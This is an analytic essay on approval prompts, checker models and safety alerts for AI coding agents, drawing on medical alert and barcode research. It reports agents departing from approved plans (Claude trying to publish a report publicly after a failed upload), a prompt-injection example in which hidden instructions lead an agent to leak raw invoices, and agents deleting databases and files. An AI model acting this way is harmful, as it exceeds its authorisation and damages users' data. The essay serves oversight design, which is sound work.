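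Fatigue research can overlook mistaken approvals caused by missing information, which more attention would do little to prevent. A programmer may read every word of a prompt to delete a folder and still approve it because the prompt doesn't show that the folder holds the only copy of something.

A log of clicks isn't enough to measure fatigue properly. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They recommend measuring a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That requires knowing the right response to each alert and how well people respond before they tire. Testers who plant a dangerous request know the right response to it, and planting it at different points in a session gives them at least a rough idea of how well people respond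 before they tire.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a study of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Auto mode's checker model judged the same commands.

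The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
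| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), only six more than the checker alone (89.0%).

People added so little as second reviewers mainly because they caught so few commands, not because they missed the same ones as the checker. The correlation between their misses and the checker's was only about 0.09. People caught 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the checker's, and 58 if they had also caught half of all commands.

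The figure of 943 also holds only if people behave the same way when they know a checker backs them up. They might read even less, just as the second searchers in Cymek's experiments searched less when they could see the first person's marks.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, which would make them overrepresented in the late group. To separate fatigue from this selection effect, researchers would have to randomize when each tester sees the command and compare testers who work at a similar pace.

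Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test environment. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. It does not list the planted commands, so outsiders can't tell whether those commands happened to suit the checker. An independent test with commands that neither the company nor its models had chosen would be more convincing.

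The testers were not working on their own code. Programmers whose own database is at risk have more reason to read a prompt and know better what a command would destroy, so 13.6% may understate how well they protect their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, which would push the figure up. Chance is a smaller concern, because with 1,053 testers the true rate for people like these is probably within about two percentage points of 13.6%.

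These doubts are unlikely to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89% for this type of prompt. If programmers working on their own code had four times the testers' catch rate, they would still catch only 54%. The size of the gap in real use is much less certain.

The study also planted only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for either side. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This is a minor worry here because the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's earlier tests, but that rate and the checker's score in this study come from different tests run at different times.

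### Prompts and plans in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Like the earlier figure of 93%, that rate alone doesn't show whether anyone reads the prompts. It is more worrying because the planted commands show that people also approve most commands they should refuse.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine some requests more closely than others. That seems right, since people who approved everything without reading it would not reject two plans in five. But a user may reject a plan because it would take too long or uses the wrong library, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. Even a safe plan often gives the user something to decide, whereas a request to list the files in a folder gives them almost nothing to decide.

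An agent can also depart from an approved plan when it meets an obstacle. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public site instead, and auto mode blocked the attempt. A user who had read and approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning of this. Yet Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

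### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

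Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at that severity level or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people doing their own work, but the comparison is much weaker because users chose their own mode. Programmers who work on production systems may prefer to approve each action, and their mistakes would do more damage in either mode, which could make manual approval look more harmful than it is. Other differences could favour manual approval. For example, auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives them more chances to do harm in a single session.

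The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Something like this could happen if sessions still get flagged when auto mode blocks a dangerous attempt. Anthropic doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions, which would avoid this problem. Anthropic's comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval in practice, but it doesn't establish that auto mode more than halves serious harm.

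### Personal review of high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though it found that people catch one dangerous command in seven. But its experiment measured how people respond to a prompt that interrupts other work and looks like dozens of earlier ones. Setting aside ten minutes to examine one change to a live database is a different task.

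In Westbrook's trial, where nurses were asked to check for errors, a single nurse caught 66% of the planted ones. Drug errors and shell commands differ too much for a direct comparison, and the nurses knew that researchers were watching. Still, the result suggests that people can find planted errors when checking is their task.

The other reason for the advice is that the checker let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands. A miss rate that is tolerable for a scratch file may not be tolerable for servers that a company's customers depend on. A careful reviewer might catch some of the commands the checker misses, but no one has yet measured how many.

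## Designing prompts and blocks that still work

The testers who caught one dangerous command in seven all saw a permission request much like the ones before it. A designer can change what a prompt asks the user to do, how it looks, what it shows, and whether the user can dismiss it. Hospitals have tried most of these changes in prescribing software, and some ran randomised trials.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Of the 56 studies without random assignment, 50 reported better prescribing, compared with only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. The non-randomised studies are weaker evidence and may overstate the benefit of alerts, so the trials deserve more weight.

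### Making the user name the target

Doctors sometimes enter a sensible order in the wrong patient's record. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to count these mistakes by searching the ordering software's records for orders that a doctor cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. Of 223 such events, 170 turned out to be wrong-patient orders.

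They then ran a trial covering 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the first group ordered as usual, the second saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them, and the third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen.

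The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and typing reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The count includes only mistakes that doctors noticed and corrected within minutes, so the trial can't show how many uncorrected mistakes either method prevented.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that typing the details took 6.6 seconds. It also describes an eight-week project in which a similar step cut wrong-patient errors by 35%. A few seconds add up when the step precedes every order. In a later trial described by Columbia University Irving Medical Center, clinicians made about 90 wrong-patient errors per 100,000 sessions. At that rate, typing would prevent about 36 errors and take clinicians 183 hours, or about five hours per error prevented.

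Preventing an error takes less time where mistakes are more common. Five emergency departments in New York made doctors wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and each error avoided took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a trial.

Typing probably works better than clicking because the doctor has to think about which patient the order is for. Simply requiring a response may have no benefit. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians and a warning about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians who had to respond dropped the order 25% of the time, compared with 28% for those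 who saw a standard warning that required no response.

For an agent, the equivalent is to make the user type the name of the account or database the agent is about to change. Suppose an agent proposes to delete "orders-prod", the database that holds a shop's live orders, and the user thinks it is deleting the test copy, "orders-test". The prompt "Type orders-prod to continue" primes the user, who can copy the name without thinking. If the prompt instead reads "Which database do you want to delete?" and hides the agent's choice, the check is independent, so the user types "orders-test" and the software finds the mismatch.

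Nobody has tested this on agents in a trial like Adelman's, and it would catch only a wrong target. A user who wrongly believes the shop no longer needs "orders-prod" will type the right name and lose the data.

Making targets look different takes none of the user's time. Newborns often enter hospital records under names such as "Babygirl Jackson". When a 50-bed neonatal unit switched to names built from the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered more than 2.5 million orders, reports fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph. Neither study was randomised, but the measures take so little effort that they are worth copying. A company could give its live databases and their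 test copies clearly different names and colours.

Some restrictions that seem just as sensible do not work. US guidance once advised hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. When the Columbia trial tested this limit, the two groups' error rates were almost the same (88 and 91 per 100,000 sessions). Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that the current version drops the advice and recommends photographs more strongly.

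### Ranking warnings by severity

Software that shows every warning the same way leaves the user to work out which ones matter. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes a common alternative with three levels. A life-threatening drug combination triggers a hard stop, which the doctor can't dismiss. For a moderately serious combination, the doctor has to give a reason for going ahead. The software displays minor warnings without interrupting the doctor.

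*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. Only one hospital ranked its warnings by severity. Over a year, the hospitals produced 71,350 warnings.

| Warnings that doctors heeded | Ranked | Unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
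| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence of doctors' attention because those warnings were hard stops, as the slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* notes. The moderately severe warnings are a better test, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. The slide suggests that doctors at the ranked hospital heeded more of them because fewer warnings interrupted their work. But the study compares only two hospitals, whose doctors, patients and software differed in other ways too.

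Removing the less serious warnings may not be enough to restore doctors' attention to the rest. A 400-bed hospital in Baltimore switched off its drug-interaction warnings of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after, using orders that triggered a single warning. Interaction warnings on these orders fell by 69%, but the share that doctors accepted rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. Even that rise could simply reflect the removal of the intermediate warnings, because doctors may always have accepted severe ones more often. Doctors accepted duplicate-drug warnings as rarely as before, and allergy warnings slightly less often.

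The design of the remaining warnings may explain the poor result. They appeared only when the doctor tried to sign a batch of orders, and different kinds of warning used the same font and colour. An interaction warning named only the two categories of drug, so the doctor had to click "Details" to learn which drugs were involved. An approval prompt has the same defect if it gives only the type of command and hides the file it affects.

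A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units had more success with warnings limited to drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that units showing only these warnings gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations, and that their patients left intensive care sooner. Four of the nine units had no interaction warnings beforehand, so part of the gain may come from introducing warnings rather than reducing them. Still, the trial measured the drugs patients received, which matters more than how often doctors clicked "accept".

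The Baltimore hospital used its database's general severity labels, whereas the Dutch units used a list drawn up for their own patients. An agent's designer faces a similar choice. A general label might mark every deletion as severe, even that of temporary files the agent created a minute earlier. A label based on what the company would lose would trigger fewer severe warnings and make each one more believable.

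### Hard stops and how to appeal them

Strom's team also tested a much stronger measure than requiring a response. Taking warfarin with Septra, the antibiotic in the San Francisco overdose, can cause bleeding. The team changed the ordering software at two Philadelphia hospitals to block the combination. A doctor who needed both drugs could still order them, but only by certifying the need through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop".

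The team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, which relied on pharmacists. Clinicians with the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% under usual practice. The block changed behaviour far more than any other prompt or warning in these randomised trials.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had gone without a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. None came to harm. Bell and colleagues note that in some cases the block led to a patient's warfarin being stopped by accident.

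The block produced 194 alerts, and clinicians gave the desired response to 111. At the usual rate, they would have done so for about 26, so there were roughly 85 extra changes. There were also four known delays, or about one for every 21 extra changes. The trial was too small to establish how many bleeds the changes prevented, so it is unclear whether they justified the delays.

The trial's main measure could not have revealed the problem, because it counted a blocked order as a success if the doctor gave up on the drug, even when the patient needed it. A company that judges a gate by the number of calls it blocks would make the same mistake.

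The board had originally rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to give other patients only the usual protection. After the study, the hospitals had a pharmacist call the doctor whenever someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV.

A phone call is a good model for appealing a block on an agent. Suppose a company's payroll agent has to pay wages by five o'clock, but a gate blocks the payment because annual bonuses have pushed the total over its ceiling. If lifting the block requires a two-day support request, everyone is paid late. If the gate instead alerts an on-duty finance manager, the manager can check the total against the list of approved bonuses and release the payment in minutes.

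The agent should not be able to grant the appeal itself, and the release should cover only that payment. Permanently raising the limit would save time next month, but it would also let through a mistaken payment of the same size. The alert should show which limit the payment exceeded and by how much, so that the manager doesn't have to work this out. Someone also has to be available to respond. A payment can usually wait an hour, but if the agent is trying to shut down a server that is leaking customer data, the leak continues until somebody answers.

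Blocks need no appeal when they stop actions that no legitimate task requires, such as sending the company's passwords to an unknown address. But people sometimes have good reasons for most dangerous actions, such as deleting a database or making an unusually large payment, so a block without an appeal will eventually stop a legitimate one. Keeping blocks rare also helps. In a review of hard stops summarised by TechTarget, one study attributed doctors' acceptance of the blocks to how seldom they appeared.

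### What the prompt should show

An action may be harmful because of something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

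The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of each volunteer's decisions were about actions that broke the user's instructions.

The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the instructions.

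| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so the true effect could be zero. It had no visible benefit when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

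The study had only 20 people per screen, and the researchers do not report assigning them at random. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media who knew their task was to judge requests. Half of those requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert that a programmer approving routine commands doesn't have.

The ratio of legitimate to unsafe requests refused would also be different in ordinary use. Compared with the short description, the fullest screen led people to refuse about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests and 6 more of every 100 legitimate ones. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and these rates held, people would refuse about 190 extra legitimate requests for each extra unsafe one. The rates probably would not hold, because alert fatigue would lead people to refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

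Adding facts to a warning can do little to change how doctors respond. A six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors tested adding the patient's latest potassium and kidney results to warnings about drugs that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. For patients whose results already put them at high risk, doctors heeded 15.3% of warnings that included the results and 16.8% of those that didn't. A fuller prompt is most likely to help someone who has set aside time to read it.

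A statement of the combined effect also has to be correct. The volunteers saw only accurate statements, so the study can't show whether people would notice a wrong one. To produce the statements in practice, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built software that records each call and tracks which files the agent made from which others. A file made from raw invoices stays labeled that way however often the agent copies or renames it. The software doesn't rely on the agent's account, and when it lacks a record, it reports the answer as unknown.

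In a separate test without people, this software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. When the software could block calls itself, one small agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. This reduction in unauthorised actions was larger than any of the screens achieved, although the attacks were scripted and the software had complete records. The researchers suggest that the software block clear violations and send a person only the cases it can't decide, with a note of the missing evidence.

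### Approving a plan instead of every step

Most agents still ask users to approve individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 stop to ask for approval while they work. A single request to reorganise code can produce dozens of prompts. Users can often stop the prompts by choosing "always allow", but Wang and colleagues point out that these permissions accumulate and no product gradually withdraws them.

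Approving a plan once would replace many of these prompts, and people seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, so a user who reads "put all invoices in report.csv, then send it to the auditor" can see the problem that isn't visible from the final step alone. But no trial has compared approving plans with approving steps, so the case for plans rests mainly on reasoning.

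The main weakness is what can happen between approval and execution. Suppose a user approves this plan for moving a shop's customer records:

1. Copy the customer table to the new database.
2. Check that both tables have the same number of rows.
3. Delete the old table.

The copy takes an hour, during which 220 new customers sign up and the shop saves their details in the old table. If the agent counts the rows before the last of these customers sign up and deletes the table afterwards, it loses some of their details even though it followed the plan exactly. The agent might also depart from the plan if the copy fails, as Claude did after its failed upload at Anthropic. Or a colleague might redirect the name "old database" to another server after the user has read the plan, so that the approved words refer to that server instead.

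The designer can prevent much of this by turning the approved plan into limits that software enforces. For this plan, the agent would be allowed only to read from one specific table, write to another, and delete the first once. The limits should use the tables' permanent identifiers, because names can change. Just before the deletion, the software would stop new sign-ups from reaching the old table and count the rows again. Any call outside the limits would need a new approval, and the permissions would expire when the task ended.

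Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues recommend a similar rule for single actions. The approval should apply to the exact call the user reviewed, and the software should check again if any detail changes. They cite earlier work on coding agents in which the action that ran was not the one the user had approved.

A plan has to be specific for software to turn it into useful limits. "Clean up the old customer data" could cover one table or every backup the shop has. Broad permissions have already caused damage. Wang and colleagues link the deletion of a live database in July 2025 by the coding agent of Replit, a software company, to a configuration that let the agent change live systems during development work. For an irreversible step such as deleting the old table, the software could require the user to type the table's name when the deletion is due, even if the user has already approved the plan.

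### Evidence and costs of each choice

| Choice | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm the target | Adelman and colleagues: 16% lower odds of a wrong-patient order | An interruption for a small benefit |
| Type the target's identity | Adelman and colleagues: 40% lower odds | About 6.6 seconds each time |
| Rank warnings by severity | Paterno and colleagues: doctors heeded 29% of moderate warnings, against 10% unranked | Someone has to rank them correctly |
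| Hard stop | Strom's trial of the near-total block: 57% desired responses, against 14% | Delays to necessary actions |
| State the combined effect | Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues: 24% of unsafe requests approved, against 33% with a log (uncertain) | More reading than a short prompt, and trust in the statement |
| Approve a plan once | No trial | The action may no longer match the approval |

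## How people work around checks

A check can also fail because people bypass it. A workaround is a way to get the task done without following the intended procedure, such as giving a drug without scanning it. A workaround can keep a warning from appearing, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert has at least had the chance to read it.

### Shortcuts around the barcode scanner

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied scanning at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, and attended meetings about the system. At one hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers also mapped each step of the process and listed the ways it could fail. The researchers also analysed a month of software logs from four of the hospitals, where nurses had to give a reason whenever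 they recorded a dose without a confirming scan.

They identified 15 types of workaround. Seven involve skipping a step, seven involve changing or adding one, and the last is recording a dose before the patient has taken it. In some of them, the nurse still scans something but the patient loses the protection:

- Nurses made spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and kept them on doorjambs, carts, belt rings or the scanner itself. Scanning a copy confirms that the drug is meant for that patient, but not that the nurse is standing beside that patient.
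- When a dose consisted of several tablets, nurses scanned one packet several times. If another packet held a different strength or a similar-looking drug, the software couldn't detect it.
- When the computer cart was too big for the room or had to stay plugged in, nurses left it in the corridor and took only the scanner to the bedside. A warning that they had the wrong patient then appeared on a screen they couldn't see.

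The researchers linked these workarounds to 31 probable causes.

| Source of the problem | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Tasks | 3 | Scanning takes longer than another method |
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, but the software accepts only one 40 mg tablet |
| Patients | 2 | A sterile dressing covers the wristband |
| Surroundings | 3 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |

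Only about six of the causes concern what nurses knew or thought, such as being unaware of a policy or believing that the pharmacy should prepare drugs for scanning. Most of the others are faults in equipment, labels, supplies or the organisation of the work. On some drugs, for example, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. But the list doesn't show how common each cause is, and the researchers could have grouped them into more or fewer categories.

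According to the logs, nurses overrode the scan for 10.3% of 307,698 drug doses and 4.2% of 142,203 patient identifications. For 77% of the overridden drug scans, the stated reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan, which could be the fault of either the label or the scanner. Nurses gave scanning being unnecessary as the reason for only four overrides in the month. But they chose these reasons themselves, and few would admit to skipping a scan to save time.

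The logs also don't show when staff scan spare wristband barcodes, because scanning a copy produces the same record as scanning the patient's wrist. A hospital that tracked only overrides would count these scans as proper checks.

### Whether workarounds cause errors

Koppel and colleagues did not measure whether workarounds led to mistakes. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues had observers in the Netherlands record workarounds and errors in 5,793 doses for 1,230 patients. Nurses used at least one workaround for 66% of doses. The most common were not scanning at all (36%) and not scanning the patient because the patient wore no wristband (28%). The odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, confidence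 interval 2.49 to 3.78).

The missing scans did not necessarily cause the extra errors, since 78% of the errors were omitted doses, which a scanner cannot detect. An omission and a workaround can also have the same cause. If the pharmacy hasn't delivered a drug, the nurse can neither scan it nor give it. If the observers counted such cases as both workarounds and errors, the definitions alone could explain part of the association.

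The time of day could also contribute to the link between workarounds and errors. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a later analysis of the same data, found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning (2.11 to 6.14). If nurses also make more mistakes in the evening, perhaps because fewer of them are on duty, workarounds and errors will rise together even if neither causes the other.

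An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose nurses use workarounds for 50% of 1,000 morning doses and 80% of 1,000 evening doses. Suppose they make errors in 5% of morning doses and 15% of evening doses, whether or not they use a workaround. Over the whole day, 11% of the doses with a workaround would involve an error, compared with 8% of the others, even though the workarounds caused none of the errors. The odds ratio would be about 1.5. The difference between shifts would have to be much larger than this to explain a ratio of 3.06, which the researchers had already adjusted for other factors.

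Skipped scans probably cause some wrong-drug and wrong-dose errors, since scanning reduces both. But unordered drugs and wrong doses made up only 14% of the errors in the Dutch study, so the overall odds ratio is weak evidence of how much workarounds increase these two kinds of error.

### Missing barcodes and abandoned scanners

Later studies suggest that many nurses skip the scan because the drug has no barcode. For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. The nurses did not scan 20% of the wristbands or 29% of the drugs. Of the 259 drugs they didn't scan, 196 had no barcode. If the nurses had scanned every drug that had one, the scanning rate would have risen only from 71% to 78%.

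The laptop's battery was also low in 13% of observations, and nurses had to fetch drugs missing from the cart from a distant medication room. Some nurses admitted that they stopped scanning when the ward was busy. The check was still worth having, because it stopped nurses from giving 11 patients a wrong drug.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, found a similar pattern. It identified materials, system design and the work environment only as barriers to scanning.

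Scanner use can also decline over time. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* covers 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital group in the first 16 months after the group introduced scanning in 2019. The share of drugs that nurses scanned ranged from 5.6% on the busiest ward to 67% on one of the quieter wards, and it fell during the study on four of the five. Some of the decline may be due to the COVID-19 pandemic, which began during the study and made it harder to take scanners into isolation rooms.

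A heavy workload can't fully explain why nurses skip scans. Two of the wards gave similar numbers of doses each day, but nurses scanned 44% of drugs on the first and 7% on the second. On the first ward, a senior nurse led a campaign that recognised the colleagues who scanned most, and senior nurses discussed and tried to fix problems with the system. Scanning there rose from under 20% to over 55%.

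The hospital's records did not reliably show why nurses skipped scans. Nurses had to choose a reason from a menu, and on four wards they most often chose the first option, "barcode unreadable". Some barcodes really were unreadable, but a nurse in a hurry would also choose the first option.

### The override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died after a nurse injected a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) contains the federal investigation's findings and the hospital's response.

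The patient, in hospital with a brain haemorrhage, needed a full-body scan but was claustrophobic and asked for something to relieve anxiety. A doctor's order for Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, went into the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. According to the Tennessee television station WBIR, the nurse went to an automated dispensing cabinet, which stores drugs behind software-controlled locks, but couldn't find Versed.

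The nurse then used the cabinet's override function, which hospitals provide for emergencies. It releases a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed an order for it. At 2:59 pm, the nurse typed "VE" and selected the first drug on the list. The cabinet searched by generic name, so it listed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles needed for breathing, and not Versed.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* recounts that the nurse put the vial in a bag and wrote "Versed" on the bag. Anyone who read only that label would have expected the sedative. The nurse gave the injection in the radiology department and left. At 3:29 pm, staff called an emergency team, which restored the patient's pulse but could not prevent brain death. Another nurse then looked at the leftover vial and realised what was in it.

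| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review | Bypassed: the override released vecuronium although nobody had ordered it |
| Warning on the cabinet | Overridden: a red box stated that overrides were for urgent orders |
| Reading the label | Skipped: the nurse read the mixing instructions but did not recheck the drug's name |
| Barcode scan | Absent: the hospital had not yet introduced scanning in radiology |
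| Double check | Conditional: hospital policy tied it to software that asked for two signatures |
| Monitoring after the injection | Absent: the hospital's medication policies did not explain how or how often to do it |

Staff in many hospitals used overrides when there was no emergency. CMS cites an ISMP official who called this a long-standing problem and said staff sometimes took drugs that had not been ordered. The red box at Vanderbilt gave the general rule for overrides. A warning that this patient had no order for vecuronium would have been much harder to mistake for a routine message.

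### The nurse's mistake and the hospital's

The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, promptly reported the error, and the hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022, a court found her guilty of criminally negligent homicide and of abuse or neglect of an impaired adult, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of how nurses reacted to the case.

There is a serious case for holding Vaught responsible. The drug's name was on the vial, and reading it would have prevented the death even if the cabinet was faulty. A hospital official told the inspectors that "there were so many things the nurse did", and mentioned the five rights and basic nursing care. CMS quotes a nursing manual that makes the nurse ultimately accountable for the drug given. Someone who has just bypassed one check also has more reason than usual to be careful with the next.

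But the inspectors also blamed the hospital for not thoroughly analysing the causes or adding enough protection against overrides of paralysing drugs, and concluded that all its patients were in immediate danger. *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018) reports that the hospital risked losing federal insurance payments until CMS accepted its plan of correction. The patient-safety organisation ECRI discussed the case in *avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*.

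Both views can be right, because whether Vaught was careless is a separate question from what would protect the next patient. After one nurse is fired, the cabinet would still display vecuronium when another nurse types "VE". Nurses would also still need to read labels if they had better equipment, since a scanner in radiology could have had a flat battery that afternoon.

Punishment can also make the system harder to fix. Hospitals depend on staff to report errors, and fear of losing their jobs or licences already discourages nurses from reporting them. If a nurse who promptly reports a mistake can end up in court, others may keep quiet about the workarounds hospitals most need to know about.

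### Standing permissions and disabled prompts

People who use AI agents rarely need to improvise a workaround, because the software often lets them turn off the prompts. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that lets the agent run a certain type of command without asking again. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that switches off permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

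Some standing permissions are sensible, such as one that lets the agent rerun the same tests. A rule that allows any Python command is much riskier, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can do, including deleting their files.

Many of the rules were the broader kind. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow all commands for Python or a similar language, which it considers nearly equivalent. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly everything if the shares are of all users, and about half did if the shares are of rule writers only.

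Some of the sessions without checks may have run on isolated copies of a project, where an agent could do little damage, so these figures don't measure recklessness. Anthropic also published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a checker model, so it had an interest in showing that people avoid prompts. Still, according to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

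### What 290 reports of file damage show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined what can happen when these checks fail. It collected 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The harm had occurred in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness.

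The researchers sorted the causes into three overlapping groups. The model was a factor in 168 reports, the software that runs the agent in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give users enough information to decide.

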